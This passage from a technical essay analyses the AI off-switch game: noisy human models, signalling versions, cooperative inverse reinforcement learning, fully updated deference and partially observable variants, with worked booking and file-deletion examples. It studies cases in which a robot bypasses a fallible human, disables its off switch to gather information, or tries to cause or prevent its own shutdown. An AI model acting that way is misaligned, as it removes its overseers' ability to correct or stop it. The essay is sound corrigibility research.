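She stops the terrible booking with probability r⁻ = 0.924. Under the corrected theorem, deferring is worth 4.4 × 0.807 − 3 × 0.076, or about 3.32, but adding up the three bookings separately gives the true value, about 3.54.

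The formula gives too low a value because it assumes that every mistake about a good booking loses the same amount. This H makes most of her mistakes where little value is at stake, so the good bookings she allows are worth 6.68 on average, compared with 6.29 for all good bookings. The proof wrongly multiplies the probability of a correct reply to a good action by e⁺, the average over all good actions. It should use the average over the good actions to which H replies correctly.

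The missing amount is a covariance, like the one that separates H from a random switch. If we split the expected value in the same way for the good actions alone, we get

E[π(U_a) · U_a | U_a ≥ 0] = r⁺e⁺ + c⁺

where c⁺ is the covariance between π(U_a) and U_a among the good actions. For bad actions, H's probability of allowing the action is 1 − r⁻ on average, so the same step gives (1 − r⁻)e⁻ + c⁻. The correct value of deferring for any human is therefore

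p⁺(r⁺e⁺ + c⁺) + p⁻((1 − r⁻)e⁻ + c⁻)

In the example, c⁺ is 0.316. Multiplying it by 0.7 gives 0.22, the difference between 3.54 and 3.32. There is only one bad booking, so c⁻ is 0.

With c⁺ and c⁻ added, seven statistics are enough. An analyst can also avoid the problem by keeping the branches separate. The tree with six paths represents the logistic human exactly if Nature's second move has a different probability for each value of the booking: 0.881 for 8, 0.622 for 2 and 0.924 for −10. The second Harsanyi transformation is therefore sound for two replies. Wängberg and colleagues lose information only when they merge branches on which H has different error rates.

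No formula that uses only the original five numbers can always give a human's value to R, because two humans can share all five and still differ in value. Suppose Ann and Beth both always stop the terrible booking. Ann allows every perfect booking and refuses every mediocre one, while Beth allows every mediocre booking but only 60 per cent of the perfect ones. Each allows five good bookings in seven, so r⁺ is the same for both. Asking Ann is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, while asking Beth is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. The five-number formula gives 3.14 for both.

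If H is more likely to allow an action the more it is worth to her, neither c⁺ nor c⁻ can be negative, so the formula never overestimates the value of asking her and usually underestimates it. A robot that used the formula would therefore ask too rarely. In the booking example with β = 21, the formula gives deferring a value of 1.38, which is less than the 1.4 from acting, so the robot would book without asking. It should ask, because deferring is actually worth 1.44.

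The gap can be larger when many actions have values near 0. In Russell's hotel example, a human might reply correctly if the booking is worth more than 10 or less than −10, and toss a coin otherwise. The slightly good and slightly bad bookings she accepts by coin toss cancel out on average, and asking her is worth 17.5, compared with 18 for a perfectly rational human. The five-number formula gives 15.5.

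The formula can also err in the dangerous direction, as it does for Beth, who makes mistakes only about the most important booking. People who panic in emergencies make similar mistakes, as do people who can judge everyday proposals but not the unusual ones with the highest stakes. For them c⁺ or c⁻ may be negative, and a robot that used the five statistics could defer when it should not.

### Random utility

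*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects to the second transformation on different grounds, calling it counterintuitive for a non-rational human to minimise her own utility. People who turn down a good hotel have usually misjudged it, and they do not want what is bad for them.

The paper uses a random utility model instead. Each option has a true utility and a random disturbance, and H picks the option with the higher sum. In the off-switch game, she allows the action if

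U_a + n > 0

where n is the difference between the disturbances for allowing the action and for switching R off. H's type now consists of her utility function and her disturbances. This is again a Harsanyi transformation, because the human in the transformed game rationally maximises a utility that includes the noise, while R's payoff depends on U_a alone.

If each disturbance is normal with standard deviation σ, H allows the action with probability Φ(U_a / (σ√2)). The paper's general formula omits the √2, but its calculation for the off-switch game includes it. With σ = 5, deferring is worth 3.49 in the booking example, close to the 3.54 for the logistic human with β = 4. If n instead has a logistic distribution with scale β, the model reproduces the logistic human exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' noisy human is therefore equivalent to a rational player with a random utility function,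 although they did not describe her that way.

Even a p-rational human fits this model. Suppose the disturbance n is 0 with probability 0.8, and 100 or −100 with probability 0.1 each. One time in five, the disturbance outweighs the real value of the booking, and half of those times it pushes H towards the correct reply. She is therefore right 90 per cent of the time, whether the booking is worth 8, 2 or −10. A constant p describes mistakes that don't depend on the stakes, such as pressing the wrong button. Mistakes of judgement become rarer as the stakes rise, so small, frequent disturbances describe them better.

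Both models of human error are still in use. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the robot assumes that people either follow the logistic rule or are "ε-greedy", meaning they choose at random in a fixed share ε of cases and choose the best option otherwise. With two replies, an ε-greedy human is p-rational with p = 1 − ε/2, since half of her random choices are correct.

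Economists have studied this sort of noise in games where every player makes mistakes and allows for the mistakes of others. They call the solution a quantal response equilibrium. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) lists the conditions under which such noisy choices are rational play in a Bayesian game. The players' disturbances must be independent of one another, each player must know only her own, and the undisturbed payoffs and the distributions of the disturbances must be common knowledge. In the off-switch game only H has disturbances, so the main requirement is that R knows how they are distributed.

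The Luce rule, which Goeree and colleagues mention, fails this test. Under this rule, a person picks an option with a probability equal to its share of the total payoff. The rule does not allow negative payoffs, so we would have to add a constant before we could use it in the off-switch game. If we add 12 to every payoff, H allows the booking worth 8 with probability 20/32, or 0.63. If we add 20, the probability is 28/48, or 0.58. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so it should not affect what she does.

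Random utility has the opposite weakness of being too flexible. Haile and colleagues proved that, in any finite game, it can reproduce any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability, if the disturbances need not be both independent and identically distributed. This holds even if each disturbance must have a mean of 0. Suppose there is no disturbance when H considers switching R off, but her disturbance for allowing the booking is −9 with probability 0.9 and 81 with probability 0.1. She then refuses even the perfect booking nine times in ten. She refuses the other two bookings just as often, so her answer is no more useful to R than a random one.

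Goeree and colleagues reply that this critique is irrelevant in practice, because applied work nearly always assumes independent and identically distributed disturbances. Under that assumption, n is distributed symmetrically around 0, so H allows a good action at least half the time. She also never becomes less likely to allow an action as its value rises. The five-statistic formula can then only underestimate her. But the assumption rules out Beth and the person who panics, so a designer who adopts it for convenience excludes the humans to whom deferring is most dangerous.

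### A third reply or a second question

Proposition 4 depends on H having exactly two replies. Freedman and Gleave's version of the off-switch game adds a third, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves R on. Suppose the booking is worth 8, waiting for a better proposal is worth 5, and switching R off is worth 0. A rational human with utility function u would accept the booking, and one with −u would switch R off, so no mixture of u and −u produces "wait". If H says "wait" by mistake one time in ten, she loses 0.3 on average. If she instead acted on −u one time in ten, her average loss, measured by u, would be 0.8.

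Nature could draw from more than two utility functions, including one that ranks "wait" first. This repair always works, because any reply is the best one under some utility function. But the representation explains little, since we would first have to know how often H gives each reply and then invent a utility function for each. Random utility needs only a disturbance for each reply and a distribution for the disturbances, so it extends more naturally to longer lists of options.

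Another difficulty arises if R can ask more than once, because a type normally stays the same throughout a game. If Nature draws k only once, an H_r with k = −1 gives the wrong answer every time, so R learns nothing by asking again. This is a fair model of a lasting misjudgement, but not of a slip of the finger. Modelling a slip would require Nature to draw k again before each reply.

R's plans depend on whether H's mistakes are independent or fixed by her type. Suppose that H is right 90 per cent of the time, and that R asks her three times and follows the majority. If her mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.972, and asking three times is worth 4.19 in the booking example. If her type is fixed, asking three times is worth 3.66, the same as asking once. R cannot tell which value is correct from the probability of a mistake alone.

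### The same behaviour with opposite utilities

Proposition 4 holds because a human who makes mistakes about u can give the same replies as a human who is right about −u. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, used the same symmetry to show that we cannot infer what a person wants from her behaviour alone. They modelled a person as a reward function, which represents her preferences, and a "planner", which turns those preferences into behaviour and contains all her biases. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it leaves her behaviour unchanged.

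We can do this to the booking example by reversing the sign of every booking's value, so that the three are worth −8, −2 and 10, and making H right 10 per cent of the time instead of 90. She still allows the booking formerly worth 8 nine times in ten, so she is now usually wrong about it. Her other replies are also unchanged. But deferring is now worth −3.66 to R and acting is worth −1.4, so R should shut down. R should therefore choose differently in the two versions, but it could not learn which is true from any record of H's replies.

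Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the reversed pair is about as complex as the original, and that some absurd explanations are simpler than any reasonable one. For example, if a person's planner produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants, she may have no preferences. They concluded that a robot needs assumptions about people that observation cannot supply.

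In the off-switch game, r⁺ and r⁻ are such assumptions. So is the assumption that disturbances are independent and identically distributed, which implies that H is right at least half the time and therefore excludes the reversed version. This problem does not arise directly in Wängberg and colleagues' tree, because Nature draws U_a first, the analyst states which payoffs belong to the real H, and R starts with the right probabilities. A designer who had to estimate those probabilities from people's choices would need independent evidence of when those people were mistaken.

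### Partners or opponents

The second transformation also changes the kind of game R and H play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give both players the payoff U_a in every case and put H's mistakes into her policy, so the game is cooperative even when H is unreliable. In Wängberg and colleagues' version, R and H_r have the same payoffs only when k is 1. When k is −1, the game is zero-sum, which gives the non-cooperative reading a formal basis.

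The two readings are equivalent for R's choice in the original game, because H_r allows each booking as often as the real H does and R's payoff is the same in both versions. If H is right 90 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 3.66 under both readings.

However, H_r's payoffs no longer measure how well the real H does. If R defers, H_r's expected payoff is 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.26, while the real H's is 3.66. The figures differ because an H_r with k = −1 counts a terrible booking as a gain of 10. Anyone using the transformed game to find which robot is best for the human would therefore have to use R's payoffs instead of H_r's.

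The readings also imply different behavior when H can do more than reply. A person who knows that she sometimes presses the wrong button would gladly agree in advance to a safeguard, such as letting R ask three times, and would tell R honestly what she likes. An H_r with k = −1 would refuse the safeguard and lie about her tastes, because she wants R to do harm. Modeling error as −u is harmless while H's only move is a single yes or no, but in a longer game it can misrepresent a clumsy human as a hostile one. If the disagreement is real, as when H sincerely but wrongly believes that a plan is good for her, the non-cooperative reading is more natural.

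### When rationality is not common belief

The Harsanyi transformation can also mislead when players are not rational. *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation* (Stuart and Hu, 2002) examined the step that turns uncertainty about a player's strategies into uncertainty about her payoffs. This step appears to depend on common belief in rationality, meaning that everyone believes the players are rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The paper showed that without this common belief, conclusions about the original game need not hold in the transformed one.

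The off-switch game shows how this could happen. If H sees R's message too late to press the switch, Harsanyi's low-payoff device models this by letting her press it for a payoff of −1,000,000. Suppose she also makes mistakes and we apply Proposition 4. An H_r with utility function −u then values pressing the switch at +1,000,000 and always presses it, so R has to account for a catastrophe caused by an action H cannot actually take. To avoid this, an analyst would have to reverse only the real payoffs and leave the artificial penalty negative for every type.

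Stuart and Hu's own solution uses a model by Aumann and Brandenburger in which a player's type includes what she does as well as what she wants and believes. The game can then include an irrational player without replacing her with a rational one.

The basic off-switch game requires much less than common belief in rationality. H_r can reply well without any belief about R's rationality. R only has to believe that H_r is rational, which is true by construction, and assign the right probabilities to her possible types.

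## Learning the human's type before acting

So far, R has relied only on the prior. A real assistant would usually know more, because it would have seen H's earlier bookings or asked her what she likes. In the game tree, this evidence splits R's information set into smaller ones, and R holds a different belief in each.

### One message about the hotel

Suppose R receives a message, either "good" or "bad", before it moves, perhaps a summary of H's reviews of similar hotels. The message is "good" with probability 0.9 if the booking is worth 8 or 2 to H, and with probability 0.2 if it is worth −10.

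The tree now has another chance move after Nature draws the type. R has six decision points in two information sets, three after "good" and three after "bad". A strategy for R assigns an action to each message, so R has 3 × 3 = 9 strategies instead of 3.

"Good" arrives with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a terrible booking after "good" is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.69, or about 0.087. The other entries follow in the same way:

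| | Before the message | After "good" | After "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 8 | 0.5 | 0.652 | 0.161 |
| Probability of 2 | 0.2 | 0.261 | 0.065 |
| Probability of −10 | 0.3 | 0.087 | 0.774 |
| Value of acting | 1.40 | 4.87 | −6.32 |
| Δ with a rational H | 3.00 | 0.87 | 1.42 |
| Reliability H needs before R defers | 59.5% | 86.8% | 84.5% |

The last row uses the earlier threshold, max{G, L} / (G + L), where G is the expected benefit from good bookings and L is the expected harm from bad ones. The message "good" multiplies G/L by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, raising it from 1.47 to 6.6.

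With a rational H, learning can only lower Δ on average. Deferring to her is worth 4.4 on average with or without the message, but the message improves what R can do alone. If R books after "good" and shuts down after "bad", it gets 0.69 × 4.87 = 3.36 on average instead of 1.4, so the average Δ is 4.4 − 3.36 = 1.04. A particular message can still raise Δ. If an independent "bad" follows the "good", the probability of a terrible booking goes back up to 0.43 and Δ rises to 3.57, higher than before R heard anything.

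Now suppose H is right 80 per cent of the time. Without the message, R asks her, and her expected utility is 2.92. With it, R never asks, whichever message arrives, and her expected utility is 3.36. She is better off even though she loses her say over the booking. This is an example of the general result that Clark cites, which Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017).

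A designer who wants R to keep asking might program it to trust its evidence less than it should. In their paper on the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this by giving the robot a noisy observation of U_a and varying how noisy it believes the observation to be. Exaggerating the noise strengthens R's incentive to defer, but H does best when R's uncertainty is exactly what Bayes' rule implies. H's loss from the exaggeration grows when R has more actions to choose from.

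### The off-switch game as a signalling game

In the example, chance sends the message. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon let H send it. They object that in Wängberg and colleagues' version R never learns anything about H's preferences. Their own version has this order of play:

1. Nature draws H's type, which consists of a utility function ν and the random noise in her choices.
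2. H observes her type and sends R a message.
3. R sees the message but not the type, and acts, defers or shuts down.
4. If R defers, H allows the action or switches R off.

A signalling game normally ends after the third step, so the researchers call this one "modified". In their risotto example, the status quo, o, is the best recipe H knows, and x is a new recipe that R proposes. R can be unsure how good either recipe is, and U_a corresponds to the difference ν(x) − ν(o).

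The solution is again a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. H now moves before R, so R can use H's message to update its prior. After any message that at least one type of H sends, R's belief must follow from Bayes' rule and H's strategy.

R's belief therefore depends on how H uses her messages. If she sent "good" whatever the hotel was worth, R would learn nothing from the message. The paper initially avoids this problem by letting each type send only one message, an accurate report of her choices.

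The message is a list of choices. For example, H prefers a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5, and one with 7 units to one with 5. R interprets the list with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It gives the function's values at any finite set of points a joint normal distribution, and a covariance function determines how closely the values at different points vary together. R can therefore learn about 6.4 units of butter from a choice involving 6.5. Each choice moves probability towards the utility functions that make it likely. The exact result is no longer a Gaussian process, so the researchers approximate it with one.

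R cannot recover ν completely, however long the list is, because error-free choices between recipes depend only on how ν ranks them. R's estimate of how much better one recipe is than another therefore depends partly on its prior. This matters for the off switch because G and L depend on differences in utility as well as on the ranking.

After the message, let R's belief about ν(x) − ν(o) have mean m and variance v, and let each of H's disturbances have standard deviation σ. Measured from the status quo, acting is worth m, and the paper's formula for deferring simplifies to

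m · Φ(m/s) + (v/s) · φ(m/s), where s = √(v + 2σ²)

Suppose m is 1 and σ is 2. If v is 4, deferring is worth 1.06 and R asks. If a longer list of choices reduces v to 1 without changing m, deferring is worth 0.76 and R acts on its own. The original paper found that R needs to be uncertain to defer to a fallible H. That requirement therefore applies to the uncertainty left after R has read the message.

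The researchers also simulated 1,000 utility functions, each with a message of 30 noisy choices, and compared four ways for R to process them. One method kept only the most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to training an ordinary neural network. With this method, R inevitably never deferred, because a single estimate left it certain and the simulated human made mistakes. The other three methods kept some measure of uncertainty and led to similar decisions, which suggests that a rough measure is enough.

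### Honesty, costs and options that H cannot compare

According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, an honest message is H's best choice, with one exception, because R tries to maximise her payoff. Suppose the booking is worth 8 to H, but she knows in advance that a disturbance of −9 will make her refuse it. Judged by her disturbed utility, she gains by persuading R that the hotel is bad. The researchers expect H to benefit from honesty when the two players meet repeatedly, but they leave the proof for later.

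They then let messages reduce utility in proportion to their length. H has already sent her list by the time R chooses, so only the penalty for the extra message needed to defer can affect R's decision. As before, a robot with no uncertainty then never defers, and an uncertain one defers only if Δ is larger than the penalty. In the booking example, with a penalty of 2, R would ask before hearing "good" or "bad" but not after hearing either. The researchers conclude that a human who values her supervisory role should not penalise messages. Their way of scaling the penalty is less convincing, because they make it proportional to |ν(o)|, the size of the status quo's utility. Whether R asks can then depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If we set the status quo's utility to 0, as the off-switch game does, the penalty vanishes.

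H may also be unable to choose. In one version of the game, she declines to rank two options if their utilities differ by less than some limit. In another, she has several utility functions, say one for comfort and one for money, and ranks one option above another only if it is better by all of them. The main results carry over, but they are weaker when H has several utility functions. Deferring to a rational H is then "never dominated", meaning that no other action is clearly better. Acting without asking may also be undominated, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that R will ask.

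### What the December 2025 paper adds

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by the same three researchers, extends the model. Developers usually require people who rate a language model's answers to pick one of two, even if they find the two incomparable. The paper proves that this forced choice can make a rational person look error-prone.

Suppose a hotel booking is better than no booking by 8 for comfort but worse by 4 for money. H gives the two equal weight on average, which makes the booking worth 2, but the weights vary a little each time someone forces her to choose. In the paper's model, her choices look like those of a person with a fixed utility function plus random noise proportional to the conflict between her two utilities. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 × (8 + 4)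 = 1.2, and she refuses the booking about 5 per cent of the time. If the booking were better on both counts, by 8 and 4, she would practically never refuse it.

A robot that is certain of her average weights would treat those refusals as mistakes and bypass her. To prevent this, the researchers propose letting her say that she cannot compare the options and having R learn several utility functions.

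Their other addition rewards R for obeying H's command to stay on or shut down. The bonus for obeying must exceed anything R could gain on its task by disobeying. For one booking worth between −10 and 8, it must be more than 18, and for ten such bookings, more than 180. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, and an infinite one would make all tasks look equally good. They therefore use a lexicographic utility, which ranks outcomes by obedience first and by task success only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of task success can outweigh one act of obedience.

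They recommend building this layer in, because R might not learn it. If the training data don't record which command H gave, R learns only whether she usually prefers shutdown. It will then try to cause or prevent its own shutdown, depending on which preference was more common.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

R can also learn while it works. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game with many rounds. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behavior, assuming that she acts like an expert working alone. In the cooperative version, H and R both act in every round and both receive H's reward.

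The game is a Bayesian game in Harsanyi's sense. Nature draws a starting state and a reward parameter θ from a prior that both players know. Only H sees θ, which is her type and stays fixed while the state of the world changes. In each round, the players see the state, act, collect the reward and observe what the other did.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem for a single agent. The agent is an imaginary coordinator who does not see θ. In each round it chooses an action for R and a rule for H that assigns an action to every possible θ. There is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the state of the world and R's current belief about θ, so R doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

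A rule for H is like one of her eight normalized strategies in the booking example, where a coordinator would have 8 × 3 = 24 options because R has three actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how fast this number grows, using an example in which H and R cook together and each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 options per round, and with ten it has more than four million. But H knows the recipe, so a planner can work out her best action for each θ from R's intended responses, much as backward induction did in the off-switch tree. The planner then has to search only R's four actions. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the probabilities of her actions depend on their expected values.

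H's best strategy often involves teaching. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, she can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and R initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.49 and she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But R would conclude that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but R makes 50 of each, worth 50.

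She gains by making one of each whenever the improvement in R's output, 90θ − 40, is more than her own loss, 1 − 2θ. When θ is below 0.5, this holds if θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. A robot that took her for an expert working alone would wrongly conclude that she was perfectly indifferent. H therefore has no reason to harm R's choices when their payoffs are identical, but she can have a reason to exaggerate.

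Teaching fails if R does not expect it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second, an L, allows a block at the side or on top. If R initially assigns probability b to the first shape, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b), however rational R assumes the builder to be. When b is 0.3, the probability rises only to 0.46, so R finishes the L whatever the builder does.

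A robot that expects the human to teach it infers instead that a block at the side indicates the first shape, because someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a restricted class of games, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step from any starting belief. In those games, the human can always correct the robot through her actions.

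### Fully updated deference

If R defers because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as an attempt by Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to convince Stuart Russell's research group, CHAI, that its approach to AI safety won't work.

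According to this argument, an uncertain robot may accept being switched off. Suppose R thinks H is equally likely to want only paperclips or only staples. R can make 100 items, so whatever it makes now is worth 50 on average. If it shuts down, H will make 60 of the kind she wants, so it shuts down. But if R could also stay on, learn what she wants by watching her, and then make 100 of the right kind, it would resist being shut down now.

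A designer cannot easily remove R's option to learn about H before acting. If R could learn nothing about H's wishes from her behaviour, it would also learn nothing from her decision to press the switch, and would have no reason to defer to her. Giving R doubts that no evidence could settle doesn't help either, because a robot that can learn nothing more acts on its average over the possible utility functions, just as it would with a single fixed one.

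Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem in their off-switch paper. In their model, R's only source of information is H's use of the switch. They noted that if R had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide what to do.

In the booking example, we can see how quickly this happens if R receives several independent messages that all read "good":

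| Number of "good" messages | Probability of a terrible booking | Δ with a rational H | Reliability H needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 3.00 | 59.5% |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.87 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.21 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 99.3% |

If H is rational and asking her has no downside, Δ approaches 0 but never falls below it, so R never gains by bypassing her. The objection therefore applies only when H makes mistakes or asking her has a downside, but both are common. An H who is right 90 per cent of the time no longer influences R's decision after two messages.

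The numbers also support the claim about foresight. Suppose R must choose now between deferring to H and disabling the switch so that it can wait for one message. Deferring is worth 7.4r − 3, where r is the probability that H is right, and waiting is worth 3.36, so R disables the switch if H is right less than about 86 per cent of the time. If R could wait for complete information, waiting would be worth 4.4, and deferring would match that only if H were always right.

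Defenders of the approach reply that a robot does no harm when it stops deferring if it has correctly learned what H wants. The case of the H who is right 80 per cent of the time supports this, since her expected utility rises from 2.92 to 3.36. On this view, the danger is a robot whose initial beliefs rule out the truth. An example from Astral Codex Ten is a robot that is sure people want paperclips and unsure only of the colour.

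This reply is right about the arithmetic, but it gives up the protection the off switch was supposed to provide. People want a switch in case they got the robot's beliefs wrong, and a small mistake is enough to cause trouble. Suppose a terrible hotel gets the message "good" with probability 0.6, but R believes the probability is 0.2. After "good", R calculates that acting is worth 4.87 and asking the 80-per-cent human is worth 4.42, so it books. The true values are 2.67 and 3.47, so asking would have been better. R's prior over types was correct, and it overrode her only because it trusted the message too much.

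Thorstad offers a different reply, arguing that a shutdown order is itself evidence. In the booking example, the force of this argument depends on how much R has already learned. After one "good", R would obey a shutdown order from an H who is right 90 per cent of the time, because her odds of being right, 9 to 1, exceed a G/L of 6.6. After two, G/L is 29.7 and R would rather continue. After three, R would obey only if she made fewer than one mistake in about 135 replies. An emphatic order may well be that reliable, but a routine one probably is not.

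The December 2025 paper's lexicographic utility avoids this competition between H's order and R's evidence. A robot that ranks obedience first shuts down on command after any number of "good" messages. But whether it asks H before acting still depends on the lower layer, where the thresholds in the table apply. It would book the hotel without asking, and H could stop it only if she noticed in time.

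## When the robot also has private information

So far, R has known nothing about the booking that H did not already know. R learned only about H's tastes even from the message "good". Real assistants often know things their users do not. A robot may have read the code it proposes to run, or learned about the builders next door to the hotel. To include such knowledge in the game, we must give R types of its own.

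Because R also has private information, H no longer knows exactly which decision point she has reached when R asks, so a dashed line joins some of her decision points in the tree too. R's choice to ask can then be evidence about what R knows.

### The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, extended the original model in this way. They define the new game as a dynamic Bayesian game, which is a Bayesian game in which the players move in turn. Its elements are

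(S, (Ω_H, Ω_R, O), P₀, u)

S is a set of possible states of the world, and P₀ is the prior over them. Ω_H and Ω_R contain everything that H and R might observe, O gives the probability of each pair of observations in each state, and u is the payoff that H and R share. Play has three steps:

1. Nature draws a state from P₀ and a pair of observations from O. Each player sees only her or its own observation.
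2. R and H move as in the original game.
3. Both players receive u_a if the action goes ahead and u_o if it does not. Both payoffs can depend on the state.

The observations are types in Harsanyi's sense. They may be correlated, and some facts about the state, such as the weather in the booking example, may appear in neither. In the original off-switch game, H observes U_a exactly and R observes the same thing whatever the state.

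Garber and colleagues assume that H is rational, that asking her does not reduce the payoff, and that both players know the structure of the game, including the prior. They look for an optimal policy pair, a strategy for R and one for H that together give the highest expected payoff. Randomising cannot raise this maximum when payoffs are shared, so they consider only strategies that assign one action to each observation.

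### The File Deletion Game

In their main example, H wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. R has obtained some code for the job from another program. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only R knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

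| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose R always defers. If H has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 to her on average, so she switches R off. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets R run it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

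If R instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, and H replies as before, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that these policies are the only optimal pair. Players who could pool their knowledge would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

R therefore bypasses a rational human whose aims it shares. She stops legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails, so her replies about it are as bad as possible from R's point of view. For this code she behaves like the anti-rational human in Wängberg and colleagues' model, although she reasons correctly and lacks only one fact about the code.

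### A question as evidence

The tree has four decision points for R, one for each combination of version and code. They form two information sets, one for each kind of code. H's four points also form two sets, one for each version, and each set contains one point with legacy code and one with modern code. Because every information set contains two points, no decision point starts a proper subgame, and subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria.

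H's belief about the code now depends on R's strategy. Let o_R be what R observes, o_H what H observes, and d(o_R) the probability that R defers after observing o_R. By Bayes' rule,

P(o_R | o_H, R asks) = P(o_R | o_H) · d(o_R) / Σ P(o′ | o_H) · d(o′)

where the sum runs over everything R might have observed. If R always asks, its question leaves the probability of modern code at 0.5. If R asks only about modern code, the question raises this probability to 1.

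The same question can also signal the opposite. Suppose R asks only about legacy code and shuts down when the code is modern. H then infers from a question that the code is legacy, so she allows it on version 1.0 and stops it on version 2.0. Given H's strategy, asking about modern code would be worth −2.5 on average, so R has no reason to change its own. The strategies form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but their expected payoff is only 3/4.

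There is even an equilibrium in which R never asks. R runs the code if it is legacy and shuts down if it is modern, for an expected payoff of 1/2. If R did ask, H would believe the code was legacy with probability 0.7 and would allow it on either version, so R would gain nothing by asking. Bayes' rule allows this belief because R never asks in this equilibrium.

The optimal policy pair avoids these poor equilibria because it requires H and R to settle on the best convention. Garber and colleagues leave perfect Bayesian equilibria to future work. Here R signals through its choice, whereas H sends the messages in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*.

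### When one player knows everything relevant

Two extreme cases are simple. Garber and colleagues call R's observation redundant if it says nothing about the state beyond what H's observation already says. Their Proposition 4.3 has two parts:

- If R's observation is redundant, some optimal policy pair has R always defer.
- If H's observation is redundant, some optimal policy pair has R never defer.

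The proof of the first part starts by supposing that R has an exact copy of H's observation. H then knows everything R knows and can make every decision at least as well as R could, so always deferring is optimal. Replacing R's copy with its original, less informative observation cannot raise the best possible payoff, and it does not change the payoff from always deferring, because R ignores its observation when it always defers. Always deferring therefore remains optimal.

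The original off-switch game is a special case, because R's observation is constant and so carries no information. The proposition also covers cases where H does not know U_a. For example, she may be unsure about the weather at the hotel, as long as R has no better forecast. R's information was also redundant in the earlier example with the messages "good" and "bad", since H already knew what the booking was worth. It would not be redundant if R had news about the builders that H had not heard.

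### More information and fewer questions

Garber and colleagues show in Propositions 4.9 and 4.11 that, between the two extremes, R can defer less often as H learns more or as R learns less, contrary to what we might expect.

For Proposition 4.9, they give H three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. R has code of type A or type B, also with equal probability:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
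| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first H can see only the first digit of the version. If it is 2, she allows the code. If it is 1, running the code is worth −3/4 on average, so she stops it. R defers with both types, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

When H can see the full version number, she still stops the code on version 1.0 but allows it on 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. If R continued to ask about everything, the payoff would be 7/6. R can raise it to 8/6 = 4/3 by running type A without asking and asking only about type B. If R asked about type A, H would allow the bad case, on version 1.1, and stop the good case, on version 1.0. H's extra knowledge improves her replies about type B, but the same replies are worse for type A.

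For Proposition 4.11, R offers to fix the bugs in H's code but may introduce new ones. H is a novice or an expert, with equal probability, and knows which. The number of bugs is equally likely to be few, some or many:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

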